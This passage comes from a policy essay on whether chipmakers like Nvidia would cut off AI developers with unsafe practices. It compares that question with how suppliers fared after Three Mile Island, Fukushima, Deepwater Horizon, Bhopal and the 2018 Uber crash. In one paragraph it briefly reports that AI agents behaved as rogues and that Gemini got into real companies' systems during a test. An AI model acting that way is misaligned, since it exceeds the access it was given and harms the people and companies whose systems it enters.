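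Nvidia's convenience isn't the only reason for that last point. The same chips can train a language model or simulate the weather, and their manufacturer usually doesn't know what a customer will do with them. A chipmaker also answers to shareholders rather than voters, so it's fair to ask why it should decide who may build advanced AI. If it designed its own safety test, the test might favor large developers that can afford staff to prepare the paperwork. Huang raised a related worry about concentration in a written statement in December, saying that the freedom to build with AI should belong to all Americans, "not limited to a handful of companies," as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps*. He added that AI models should undergo rigorous evaluation and have safeguards.

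On this view, governments should set the limits and suppliers should follow them. Huang takes this position on exports. He told Congress in prepared remarks that "national security must set the boundaries" and that Nvidia's duty to obey export law was unconditional, according to IBTimes UK's *'We Cannot Make the Same Mistake'*.

The position is harder to defend on AI safety because Huang also opposes new laws there. If the supplier shouldn't judge and the government shouldn't add rules, existing law is the only outside check on developers, who otherwise judge themselves. Even on exports, Huang may not simply accept the boundaries others set. At a Senate hearing on December 3, Senator Elizabeth Warren alleged that he had lobbied hard to remove restrictions on chip sales to China from the previous year's defense bill (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before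 the Senate Banking Committee*).

Nvidia already evaluates customers when it invests in them. At the Goldman Sachs conference, Huang defended these investments by calling himself "an informed investor" who needs "a sure thing." A supplier that studies a company closely enough to buy its shares could ask about safety in the same meetings, although knowing whether a customer trains models safely is different from knowing whether it can pay.

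### Buyers Nvidia has refused

Nvidia has turned customers away for reasons unrelated to unsafe AI. In July the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had set up a list of approved buyers in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan to stop chips from reaching China through other countries. More than half of its previous customers in the region, mainly small AI cloud companies, failed the first round of checks, though they could make changes and apply again. The report relied on three anonymous sources, and Reuters couldn't confirm it at the time, as SMARTmania notes.

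A broader halt followed in November. Manufacturers including Dell and Supermicro told customers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that Nvidia wasn't letting them ship server orders, according to a Financial Times report that Engadget summarizes. It was unclear whether the halt was temporary. The US Commerce Department had just issued new rules to stop Chinese AI companies from renting advanced chips in the region. It had also put Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer that had leased computing power to Chinese companies, on its list of businesses that need a license to receive controlled goods.

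If these reports are right, Nvidia can quickly stop supplying a large group of buyers when it has a strong enough reason. Export law provides one, because violating it can bring penalties on Nvidia itself, soon and with some certainty. A chipmaker that supplied a careless AI developer would face only a possible backlash years later, which its competitors would share.

There seems to be no public report from October to early December 2026 of any chipmaker refusing a sale, delaying it or attaching conditions to it because the customer's AI was unsafe. A chipmaker might have done so privately, by moving an order back a few months without giving a reason. Huang speaks only for Nvidia, and AMD, Broadcom, TSMC or ASML could take a different position.

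### Why a promise to cut off a buyer proves little

Huang's answer in London would mean more if Nvidia had said what counts as unsafe. SMARTmania noted in October that nothing yet showed how the company would recognize unsafe AI. Recent events suggest its threshold is high. The Free Press Journal reported that Google had confirmed its Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. According to CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research*, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed rogue behavior by their agents. Huang described the industry's troubles as growing pains. He may have talked to these customers privately, but without a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether he ignored unsafe behavior or didn't consider it unsafe. Developers can't tell either, so the threat gives them little guidance about what to change.

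Nvidia would also need a way to find out what a developer is doing. Even the location of chips can be hard to establish. Huang said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China, while Warren said that some of its chips were reportedly turning up in data centers there. An inspector could in principle go and count the chips, but it is much harder to see from outside whether a developer tested a model properly before giving it access to the internet. Huang also said Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to customers it believed were diverting them to China. A supplier can more easily meet a standard based on its own beliefs if it doesn't investigate its customers closely.

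Finally, Huang gave up nothing by saying yes, and almost any chief executive would give the same answer, whether or not they meant it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that Huang would cut off an unsafe developer. If 95% of executives who would do it say yes, and 90% of those who wouldn't also say yes, his answer should raise that estimate only to about 51%.

Refusing an order would be far more informative than talk because it costs money. If 30% of sincere executives and only 1% of insincere ones had turned down a large order on safety grounds by now, one refusal would raise the estimated chance that an executive is sincere from 50% to about 97%. These percentages are invented, but a refusal would be much more informative than talk as long as insincere executives talk freely and rarely give up revenue.

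## What Three Mile Island did to reactor suppliers

No chipmaker has been through an AI disaster, so the closest test of the commercial argument is what happened to nuclear reactor suppliers. In the 1970s, US utilities bought reactors from four companies: Westinghouse, General Electric (GE), Babcock & Wilcox and Combustion Engineering. Like chipmakers, they sold expensive equipment that their customers operated, and one customer's mistake could turn the public against every supplier.

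### The accident and the government's response

On March 28, 1979, a pump failed at the newer of the two reactors on Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The operators misread their instruments, decided the reactor held too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. Part of the core melted. Little radiation reached the public, but thousands of people left their homes, and cleanup, liability and lawsuits cost more than $4 billion.

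Stricter rules soon followed the accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, stopped issuing operating licenses for ten months and began requiring approved evacuation plans, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983). It also ordered changes to operator training and control rooms. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, uses the accident as a precedent for how the public might react to a serious AI accident. Three Mile Island is good evidence that governments respond with stricter rules, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that those rules then reduce a supplier's sales.

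### Orders collapsed before the accident

Utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors by 1975, and they placed their last orders in 1978, the year before the accident. People often say the accident ended reactor orders, and AIER (2026), a free-market think tank, wrongly writes that they ended in 1979. The yearly figures below are from the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*.

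| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders canceled | Operable reactors at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 21 | 0 | 22 |
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | 27 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 55 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 57 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 63 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 67 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 70 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 69 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | 71 |
| 1981 | 0 | 9 | 75 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | 78 |
| 1983 | 0 | 6 | 81 |

Reactor orders fell by 90% between 1973 and 1975. From 1975 to 1978, utilities ordered 13 reactors and canceled 37, so suppliers lost more orders than they won in the four years before the Three Mile Island accident. Utilities ordered no reactors from 1979 through 2003, when the series ends. Of the 124 cancellations in the series, 53 came before 1979 and 71 from 1979 on.

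Utilities eventually canceled all 41 reactors they had ordered after 1973, according to Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...*. Some of the cancellations came after the accident and may have been partly due to it.

The collapse in reactor orders was visible before the accident. In January 1978, fourteen months earlier, Montgomery and Quirk's *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* described the industry's history as a "rags-to-riches-to-rags story." By its count, cancellations exceeded new orders by nine in 1975 and 1976 combined.

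### Why utilities had stopped ordering

A utility orders a reactor many years before it needs the electricity, so it has to rely on long-range forecasts of demand. US electricity use grew by about 7% a year from around 1960 until the early 1970s, fast enough to double in ten years. Growth slowed after the 1973 oil shock, and by the late 1970s it was around 3%, at which doubling takes more than twenty years. Utilities had already ordered plants for the faster growth. They normally aim to have 15–20% more capacity than peak demand, but Koomey and Hultman calculate that they had 35% more by 1975.

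In the second half of 1974, utilities postponed about half of all their nuclear projects, citing money troubles and lower forecasts of electricity demand, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*.

Reactors were also getting more expensive. Montgomery and Quirk report that plants completed in 1972 cost an average of $217 per kilowatt of capacity, and those completed in 1976 cost $560. They blame the increases before 1970 mainly on shortages of parts, labor and regulators' time. They think the main causes after 1970 were environmental reviews, antitrust reviews and stricter safety standards, which opponents of nuclear power had pushed for in licensing hearings.

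Andrew Benson (2021) finds in *Three Essays on the Political Economy of Nuclear Power* that nuclear regulation escalated sharply from about 1970. In 1971, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal court ruled that the government had to prepare its own environmental study of each proposed reactor. Benson (2022) finds in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* that regulators took 14 months on average to review construction permits they issued before the ruling, 40 months for applications already under review at the time, and 33 months for later ones. Benson cautions that the ruling can't explain all of this increase, because reviews had been getting longer since the late 1960s.

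Benson's dissertation, which Trout cites as evidence of the regulatory backlash to the accident, is poor evidence for it. Staff at the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, published 36 new guides to the design and construction rules in 1973, the most in any year, and the number of new and revised guides began to fall in 1979. Benson suggests that this was because few new reactors were left to review, or because the accident took up the staff's time. Guides are only one way to regulate, so their decline doesn't show that rules became looser. But most of the tightening that Benson measures happened without a major accident.

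This is also a problem for the chipmaker argument, because favoring safer buyers can at best prevent the rules that a catastrophe would bring. In the early 1970s, court cases, a new environmental movement and critics of the regulator were enough to bring strict nuclear rules. If AI rules tighten for similar reasons, a chipmaker could lose sales even if all its customers were careful.

The Energy Information Administration counted 100 reactor cancellations by the end of 1982 and sorted the reasons utilities gave, allowing several for each reactor. Utilities cited lower demand forecasts for about half of the reactors, trouble raising money for 44, changing rules and licensing delays for 37, cheaper alternatives for 18, and denial of state permission for six. No utility blamed regulation alone for a cancellation. *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980), a report by Congress's auditors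 at the GAO, lists similar reasons for power plants in general.

These counts don't fully separate the causes. A new safety rule can delay a plant, which adds interest costs, and the utility may then report that it couldn't raise the money. The agency warns that the reasons utilities gave were not necessarily the real ones.

From 1972 to 1982, utilities canceled 39 coal, oil and gas units with a planned capacity of about 23,000 megawatts, compared with almost 110,000 megawatts for the 100 canceled reactors. Slower demand affected both kinds of plant, so the gap suggests that reactors had additional problems. The agency points to their higher cost, longer construction and less predictable final price, all of which existed before the accident.

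### What the accident may have added

The accident can't have caused the fall from 42 orders to 2, but it might have prevented a recovery. Montgomery and Quirk noted that orders for reactors, like those for other industrial equipment, had always come in waves. Orders had soared in 1966 and 1967, dropped to a low in 1969 and climbed to their peak in 1973. Montgomery and Quirk couldn't tell whether the new slump was temporary or permanent.

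After the accident, the industry still expected a recovery. In March 1981 the head of its trade association predicted that orders would return in three to four years, according to the newspaper report *Whole nuclear industry is facing a meltdown*, but he was wrong. Public support had weakened by then. In Harris polls, Americans favored building more plants by 57% to 31% before the accident, but they were evenly split by December 1980.

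Koomey and Hultman doubt that orders would have recovered even without the accident. Utilities had far more capacity than they needed through 1984. Interest rates reached about 20% around 1980, which greatly raised the cost of plants that took a decade to build. Over ten years, a borrowed dollar grows to $2.16 at 8% interest and to $6.19 at 20%. A 1978 law also let independent companies sell electricity to utilities, so utilities could get power without building plants. Koomey and Hultman conclude that these and other problems together did more than the accident to prevent new orders, though they don't quantify any of them.

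The accident probably did more damage to existing orders for unfinished reactors. Utilities had 125 of these orders at the end of 1978. They completed 51 of the reactors by 2003, canceled 71 and stopped work indefinitely on three.

Utilities also began canceling reactors at a higher rate. From 1975 to 1978, they canceled about a fifth of the unfinished reactors they had on order. From 1979 to 1982, they canceled 38%, or 48 reactors, which was about 22 more than they would have canceled at the earlier rate. The accident could account for some of that increase, but so could the jump in interest rates at the same time.

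Finishing a plant also became more expensive. The regulator could order changes to plants it had already licensed, called backfits, and to plants under construction. Koomey and Hultman found that construction times rose sharply for reactors begun in 1973 and peaked for those begun in 1974. Many of these plants were probably far enough along in 1979 to need expensive rework, while builders could more easily change the plans for later ones. Koomey and Hultman call this pattern suggestive but not conclusive, and point out that costs and delays also grew in France, Germany and Britain, which had no comparable accident.

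Another study casts doubt on whether the accident caused the 72% worldwide decline in reactor construction that CNAS cites. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013) followed 31 countries from 1965 to 2009 and, after accounting for their energy use, found no worldwide negative effect of the accident on reactor construction. This doesn't rule out an effect in the United States.

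The suppliers may have lost existing orders for roughly twenty reactors because of the accident, plus some chance of a recovery in the 1980s. That would be a serious loss, but much smaller than the fall in orders from the 1973 peak, which people usually have in mind when they say Three Mile Island destroyed the industry.

### What the suppliers had left to sell

Reactors take so long to build that the suppliers stayed busy for years after orders stopped. In 1981 Westinghouse still had 40 reactors under construction or on order, GE 35, Combustion Engineering 21 and Babcock & Wilcox 11, according to *Survival of the Nuclear Industry in the United States and Abroad*, a 1984 report by the congressional Office of Technology Assessment. A year after the accident, TIME reported in *It’s dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten* that GE had received no orders since 1975.

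Westinghouse was the best placed of the four. TIME reported that it had built 25 of the 72 US plants then licensed and held orders for 69 reactors, 24 of them abroad. Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors at Three Mile Island, had no new orders.

In 1981, GE's power systems chief said that without new orders the industry would last only three or four more years. The suppliers' backlog of manufacturing work was due to run out in 1984. By then they had closed, mothballed or repurposed many of their factories, and US capacity to build reactor equipment had fallen by about two-thirds.

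But operating plants still needed suppliers. Utilities needed repairs, spare parts and training, and they had to refuel each reactor about every 18 months, which required people who understood its physics. The number of operable reactors grew from 69 in 1979 to 112 in 1990 as utilities finished plants they had ordered years earlier, and nuclear electricity output more than doubled. A supplier could therefore have more plants to service each year without selling any new ones, and Westinghouse's nuclear business came to rely on services, fuel and training.

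The accident even created some of this work. The Office of Technology Assessment cites an estimate that backfits and rework would take 30 to 50 years of contracted engineers' time per operating plant, enough to employ 3,000 to 6,000 technical people a year. Rules adopted after Three Mile Island caused much of it. The suppliers had mixed feelings about the work because they didn't know how long it would last and expected backfit costs to discourage utilities from ordering new plants.

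Jobs show that suppliers had substantial work left, but not whether it earned as much as selling new reactors would have. Much of the work also went to other companies, because suppliers now had to compete with consultants who had dominated the service business.

Companies that made parts had less other business to rely on. Those that supplied only new plants had often built special factories and testing facilities, and many of these closed. Companies with other customers had to decide whether keeping up the nuclear paperwork was worthwhile. One manufacturer said it sold a valve for about $300 but had to charge $4,000 for the same valve with nuclear certification. The number of US companies holding that certification fell by 15–20% in the first few years after the accident.

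By the end of 1982, utilities had spent about $10 billion on reactors they then canceled, and regulators generally let them recover most of it from electricity customers and taxpayers. A utility that canceled could also owe the supplier a penalty. A canceled order was therefore worth less to a supplier than a completed one, but usually more than nothing.

An event study of share prices, like Barnett and King's on chemical accidents, could in principle show what investors thought Three Mile Island had cost the suppliers. *The economic consequences of regulatory accounting in the nuclear power industry* studies the buyers instead. It finds that investors reacted negatively when utilities announced that they were abandoning reactors, even though regulators generally treated the utilities well. GE and Westinghouse would be difficult to study in the same way because they made so many other products,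 including light bulbs and jet engines at GE, that a change in reactor prospects might barely move their share prices.

Foreign companies eventually took over three of the four suppliers' commercial reactor businesses. The Swedish-Swiss company ABB bought Combustion Engineering, and the French company Framatome took over Babcock & Wilcox's commercial nuclear services. The British company BNFL bought Westinghouse's nuclear business in 1999 and sold it to Toshiba of Japan in 2006.

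### The warning Babcock & Wilcox did not pass on

The chipmaker argument assumes that a supplier with enough to lose will try to prevent an accident. Babcock & Wilcox had a chance to prevent the Three Mile Island accident at little expense. In September 1977, eighteen months earlier, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The operators also misread the signs and cut back the emergency cooling. But the reactor was running at only 9% of full power and they stopped the leak after about 20 minutes, so the incident did no serious damage.

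The Kemeny Commission, which investigated Three Mile Island for the president, found that people inside Babcock & Wilcox had understood the danger. More than a year before the accident, an engineer warned in an internal memo that if the events at Davis-Besse had happened at full power, they could well have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. He wanted the company to tell its customers when operators must leave the emergency cooling on. Another department had questions about the proposed instructions that nobody resolved, and the company sent nothing before the accident. The NRC had also looked into Davis-Besse but failed to warn other plants.

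By the inequality *d* × *q* × *L* > *C*, this should have been an easy decision. The instructions would have cost almost nothing, they addressed the exact mistake that later wrecked the reactor, and the supplier stood to lose a great deal. The warning failed because nobody who had the information also had the authority and the urgency to act on it. A chipmaker could have the same problem if its safety researchers worried about a customer but its sales staff decided which orders to fill first.

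The case shows that a commercial reason to prevent an accident isn't enough to make a company do it. But it would be going too far to conclude that suppliers ignore safety, because the engineers at Babcock & Wilcox did raise the alarm, and official inquiries rarely cover suppliers that successfully pass on a warning.

The plant's owner later sued Babcock & Wilcox. Trout recounts that the two sides settled abruptly, under pressure from other reactor owners, after damaging information began to emerge about the plant owner's practices and the manufacturer's quality control. The other owners wanted to limit the harm to the industry's reputation. Here, this shared reputation gave companies a reason to keep quiet about safety problems as well as to fix them.

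### How suppliers protected themselves from lawsuits

Reactor suppliers worried about accidents long before 1979, mainly because of liability. *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986) recounts that in 1953 the Eisenhower administration wanted private companies to develop nuclear power and planned to leave the financial risk with plant owners. Private insurers wouldn't cover anything close to the damage a large accident could do, and reactor manufacturers told Congress that they couldn't risk their companies' survival.

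Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Operators of large reactors had to buy as much private insurance as they could get, then about $60 million. The government would cover up to $500 million more, and nobody would owe the public anything beyond that total. The protection covered suppliers as well as operators, so claims from an accident at a utility's plant couldn't bankrupt a supplier such as Westinghouse. Congress has extended the law repeatedly, most recently in 2024.

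The act gave suppliers less reason to worry about damage to the public, but it couldn't protect them from losing orders. After 1957, lost sales were therefore one of the main things a supplier still had to fear from an accident at a customer's plant. The chipmaker argument depends on the same fear, which didn't lead Babcock & Wilcox to send even a warning letter before the accident at Three Mile Island.

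Fear of lost sales also did not make suppliers noticeably choosy about their customers while they were building the market. From 1963 to 1966, GE and Westinghouse competed for utilities by offering complete plants at a fixed price. Montgomery and Quirk report that GE agreed in December 1963 to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for $132 per kilowatt, cheap enough to beat coal there. The suppliers took on a large financial risk to win customers who had never run a reactor of that size. They lost money on these contracts, and GE stopped offering them in June 1966.

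### Operators policed each other

After the accident, reactor owners began monitoring each other. In 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, grades them and collects good practices. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a separate company that the owners jointly own, insures their plants and requires the owners to belong to INPO. It now uses INPO's inspections in setting premiums, so the owner of a badly run plant can pay more even before anything goes wrong.

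INPO relies mostly on peer pressure, but Trout describes a case in which it got two top executives at one plant owner removed by passing damaging information to the NRC. This worked because the NRC could revoke a license. Trout also cites research suggesting that the owners kept policing themselves partly because they feared stricter regulation if they stopped.

Reactor owners had better reasons than suppliers to police careless operators. They had billions of dollars invested in plants that the government could shut down, and Three Mile Island had shown them how much one careless owner could hurt the rest. Their staff also ran reactors every day, so they could tell when someone else was running one badly. AI developers resemble the reactor owners more than chipmakers do. If AI followed the nuclear pattern, developers would do the policing, and only after the first disaster.

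Existing insurance hadn't been enough to bring this about earlier. Owners already had liability cover from an ordinary insurer, which made some effort to monitor them. Trout thinks a mutual insurer works better because the owners pay for each other's accidents. A chipmaker could support something similar among its customers, for example by giving priority to developers that join an outside inspection scheme. It would then rely on the inspectors' judgment of who is careful, which might well be better than its own.

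### How far the comparison holds for chips

A chipmaker estimating *L*, the profit it would lose to new rules, should count only sales it would otherwise have made. Reactor suppliers would have greatly overestimated their loss if they had compared sales after 1979 with those of 1973. In the earlier invented example, rules cost the chipmaker 40 a year for ten years, and it could afford to spend 1.23 a year on favoring safer buyers. If an ordinary slump would have taken 30 of that 40 anyway, it could afford to spend only 0.31 a year.

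Utilities ordered reactors for demand they expected a decade later, and suppliers built factories for orders that never came. Chip orders also depend on forecasts, because cloud companies and developers are buying chips for AI services they hope to sell. If those forecasts proved too high, orders could fall without any accident, and people would blame a later disaster for more of the decline than it caused.

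A backlash would probably hurt a chipmaker sooner than it hurt reactor suppliers. Reactor suppliers still had construction work five years after the accident, while a chipmaker fills most orders much faster. A chipmaker also has less service work to rely on, because chips, unlike reactors, don't need refueling that only the manufacturer knows how to do.

Chipmakers have one commercial advantage over reactor suppliers, because chips wear out or become outdated in years rather than decades. A utility with enough reactors might not need another for a generation, but a developer has to keep replacing chips just to keep running its existing models. A ban on new reactors would have stopped almost all equipment sales to such a utility, while a ban on training larger models would still leave chipmakers with replacement sales.

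Reactor suppliers also knew more than chipmakers do about what could go wrong. Babcock & Wilcox had designed the reactor that failed, had seen a similar failure at the Davis-Besse plant and knew which instruction the operators needed. A chipmaker doesn't design the models that its customers train, and its chips could work perfectly during an AI catastrophe. It might have no equivalent of the Davis-Besse memo unless developers told it about their near misses, and they would be reluctant to do that if it used the information to decide who gets chips.

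## What accidents in other industries did to suppliers

The nuclear industry had almost stopped ordering reactors before the Three Mile Island accident, so that case can't show how an accident affects suppliers that can sell everything they make. Accidents in other industries provide some of that evidence. For each one, a chipmaker would want to know what rules followed, how far suppliers' sales fell, how long the loss lasted, and whether any supplier was already screening its customers for safety.

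### Fukushima hurt miners more than reactor suppliers

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Within three days, the German government said it would rethink its nuclear policy, and it later passed a law to close all of the country's reactors. Japan required its reactors to meet new safety standards before they could restart, which kept most of them idle for years.

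The French company Areva, which built reactors, made fuel and mined uranium, lost hardly any orders at first. AREVA's *First half 2011 financial results* (2011) put cancellations at close to €200 million, against a backlog of more than €43 billion. Cancellations had reached €936 million by the end of 2012, according to World Nuclear News' *Areva revenues up in 2012*, but new orders offset them and the backlog stayed at about €45 billion, or nearly five years of revenue. Customers who had signed long contracts mostly kept to them, so the backlog was a poor guide to what they would buy later.

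Areva's sales fell by 2.6% in 2011, the year of the Fukushima accident. Its fuel sales fell by 12.6% because idle Japanese plants didn't need fuel, Expatica reports. The company made a record loss of €2.42 billion, after a profit of €883 million the year before, according to AFP's *Fukushima disaster pushes France's Areva to record loss* (2012). Most of the loss came from a write-down of about €2 billion on assets such as uranium mines, which Areva now expected to earn less from. A chipmaker estimating its own potential loss would therefore need to look beyond the first year's sales. But Areva had bought many of these mines in 2007, near the top of a uranium boom, so it may have overpaid for them regardless of the accident.

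Uranium miners did worse. In the first days after the earthquake, shares in two Canadian miners, Uranium One and Denison, fell by more than 27% and 22% respectively. Japan took 18–20% of the shipments of a third, Cameco, but its head told reporters that the drop in its shares was "driven by emotion" and that he expected no significant direct effects in the short or long term (Red Deer Advocate). Later in 2011, uranium shares as a whole were down more than 40% since the earthquake, according to *Sea of red for uranium sector as price drops to Fukushima lows*.

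The investors were closer to the truth than Cameco's chief executive, as some suppliers were still losing business six years after an accident in another country. In January 2017 TEPCO, the owner of Fukushima Daiichi, tried to end a supply contract, arguing that government rules had kept its reactors shut for 18 months in a row. Cameco (2017) rejected the termination notice and said it would pursue its legal rights. It later announced that it was suspending production at McArthur River, the world's largest uranium mine (Seeking Alpha's *Uranium names poised to gain on 'biggest catalyst since Fukushima'*). The accident wasn't the only cause, because mines in Kazakhstan had kept increasing their output into a weak market.

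*Political discretion and risk* (Aliyev, Devinney and colleagues, 2023) studied the share prices of 322 Australian and Canadian uranium companies after Fukushima. It is one of the few event studies of an accident that looks at suppliers rather than plant operators. Investors saw the most risk in companies whose projects were in countries with moderate checks on government. Governments there can change the rules more easily than those under strong checks. Miners also can't expect a deal with whoever holds power to last, as they can where there are almost no checks.

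Ferstl, Utz and Wimmer (2012), in *The Effect of the Japan 2011 Disaster on Nuclear and Alternative Energy*, studied power companies in four countries and deliberately excluded suppliers. After adjusting for general market movements, shares in Japanese nuclear companies fell by an average of 9.9% in the first week, or 3.0% without TEPCO. Shares in the two German companies fell 6.4%, a weakly significant result, and shares in American companies fell 3.2%, which could easily be chance. Investors may have worried more about how a government would react than about how close a company was to the accident. That matters for chipmakers, which sell in many countries and could lose one market while keeping the others.

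Before the accident, reactor suppliers had started to think about screening buyers. In 2008 the main exporters began drafting a shared code of conduct with help from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and published it in September 2011. Before signing a contract, a supplier is supposed to judge whether the buyer's country has joined the international convention on nuclear safety and has a competent regulator. The code is voluntary, and it wouldn't have excluded Japan, which had both a regulator and decades of experience.

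### Drilling suppliers recovered quickly after Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, an oil well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. The explosion killed 11 workers, and oil leaked for almost three months. BP had hired the rig, Deepwater Horizon, from Transocean. Cameron, an equipment maker, had supplied the blowout preventer, a stack of valves that should have sealed the well.

At the end of May 2010, the US government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling, which idled 33 rigs. A judge blocked the order in June, and the government issued a new one in July, which it lifted in October. Permits then came slowly, and the government didn't issue the first one for a comparable well until the end of February 2011. A rig owner that worked only in the deep Gulf lost nearly all new business for most of a year.

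But rigs can move, and Diamond Offshore, another rig owner, sent one to Egypt and one to the Republic of Congo during the halt. Oil rose to around $100 a barrel in 2011, so there was plenty of work elsewhere. Within about three years, more rigs were drilling in the deep Gulf than before the spill. Oil production there took longer to recover, falling from about 1.55 million barrels a day in 2010 to about 1.25 million in 2013 before setting a new record in 2016.

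After the Deepwater Horizon accident, new rules created business for equipment makers, because drilling companies needed outside engineers to certify their blowout preventers, and many ordered new ones. Cameron had made the blowout preventer that failed, but its revenue grew from about $6.1 billion in 2010 to $8.5 billion in 2012. Much of that growth came from the high oil price and worldwide demand for new rigs. Cameron's most visible loss from the accident was a $250 million settlement with BP. Transocean, which owned the rig, agreed to pay the US government $1.4 billion. These suppliers lost more to settlements and fines than to any lasting fall in demand.

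There seems to be no record of a rig owner refusing to work for BP on safety grounds before the spill, even though an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery had killed 15 people in 2005. Drilling contracts gave rig owners little reason to turn away unsafe customers. BP had agreed to cover Transocean, the rig's owner, for claims over oil leaking from the well, so on paper BP bore most of the cost of a spill.

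### Bhopal led chemical companies to police themselves, at first badly

The 1984 gas leak in Bhopal came from a pesticide plant run by the Indian subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company. Two years later Congress required US plants to report their toxic emissions publicly, and stricter rules on preventing chemical accidents followed in the early 1990s. Investors had expected new regulation. The accounting researchers Walter Blacconiere and Dennis Patten found that shares in 47 other US chemical companies fell after the leak, and fell less at companies that had already disclosed more about their environmental record.

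The public blamed the whole chemical industry, and only Americans who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Yet chemical sales had no lasting fall comparable to the fall in reactor orders. Farms and factories needed the products whatever people thought of their makers.

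In 1989 the industry's US trade association started Responsible Care, a safety and environmental program that every member had to adopt. Nash points out that trade associations have imposed such codes only in industries that the public distrusts or considers unsafe. The program contained more than 100 management practices, including some for dealing with suppliers and customers. But each company chose its own targets and graded its own progress, and could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less office paper. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist," and the association expelled no members.

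King and Lenox tested whether the program worked. They added up each company's reported emissions of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity, and compared plants with others of similar size in the same line of business. Large and well-known companies, which had the most reputation to lose, were more likely to belong, and so were companies that polluted more than their peers. From 1990 to 1996 members improved no faster than nonmembers. In the simpler comparisons they improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies.

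The industry cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the period. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have helped by drawing attention to the companies outside it, which began cutting emissions faster while members continued at their old pace. They also warn that members may have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were. A chipmaker that judged developers by their incident reports would face the same problem.

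Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety program, shows how a chipmaker could go wrong by giving priority to members of a safety scheme. If membership requires little and nobody checks, careless developers have the most to gain from joining, and the chipmaker could end up favoring them. The chemical industry later added outside verification and a way to discipline members. Looking back in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, Andrew King thinks these changes helped.

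### The Uber crash and Nvidia's chips

Nvidia has already supplied a customer whose AI system killed someone. On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street in Tempe, Arizona. Police video showed that the backup driver was looking away from the road until seconds before the crash (Fortune, 2018). Uber stopped its tests in Tempe, Pittsburgh, San Francisco and Toronto (Korosec, 2018, *Uber Halts All Self-Driving Car Testing After Fatal Accident*).

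Ten weeks before the crash, Nvidia (2018) announced jointly with Uber that its technology would run the AI computing system in Uber's self-driving cars and trucks. After the crash, Jensen Huang said that Uber bought Nvidia's chips but did not use Drive, Nvidia's own self-driving platform, and "develops their own sensing and drive technology" (quoted in The Drive's *Nvidia CEO Distances His Company From Uber After Fatal Self-Driving Car Crash*). His statement is consistent with the earlier announcement. A chipmaker whose customer caused an AI catastrophe would probably say much the same.

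Nvidia also suspended its own self-driving tests on public roads, though it kept human-driven cars on the road to gather data. When the news came out on March 27, its shares fell 7.8%, which cost shareholders more than $11 billion (Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia halts self-driving tests in wake of Uber accident* (2018)). After two days they were down about 9.5%, according to Fudzilla's *Nvidia denies its tech was involved in Uber crash* (2018).

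Lost sales can't explain a fall of that size. Nvidia's revenue from the whole car industry was about $558 million in the fiscal year that had just ended, and the first day's fall in its market value was roughly 20 times that. Investors may have become less hopeful about self-driving cars in general. Part of the fall probably had nothing to do with the crash, because technology shares fell broadly that day and the Nasdaq index lost about 3%.

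Huang said that week that he expected investment in self-driving technology to rise after the crash (Autoblog (2018)), and Nvidia's car revenue grew to about $641 million the following year. Arizona suspended Uber's permission to test, and Uber closed its program there in May, but no federal law against self-driving cars followed. Uber later sold its self-driving unit but remains a partner of Nvidia, and the two plan to launch robotaxis in 28 markets by 2028 (Nvidia (2026)).

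US accident investigators later found that Uber's self-driving division had no safety plan and no dedicated safety manager at the time of the crash. A supplier could have learned this by asking, without understanding Uber's software. There is no public sign that Nvidia asked, and it had little commercial reason to, because its car business was small and the crash cost it little.

One death in a road crash is far from an AI catastrophe, so Nvidia's quick recovery is weak evidence of how a disaster would affect chip sales. The crash is better evidence of how a chipmaker behaves, since Nvidia paused its own testing within days but kept supplying the customer.

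### DNA suppliers screened customers before any disaster

Companies that make DNA to order began screening their customers without waiting for a disaster. A laboratory sends a genetic sequence, and the company builds the molecule and ships it. Nearly all orders are harmless, but someone could order pieces of a dangerous virus and assemble them. In 2006 a reporter at the *Guardian* bought a short piece of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a London address.

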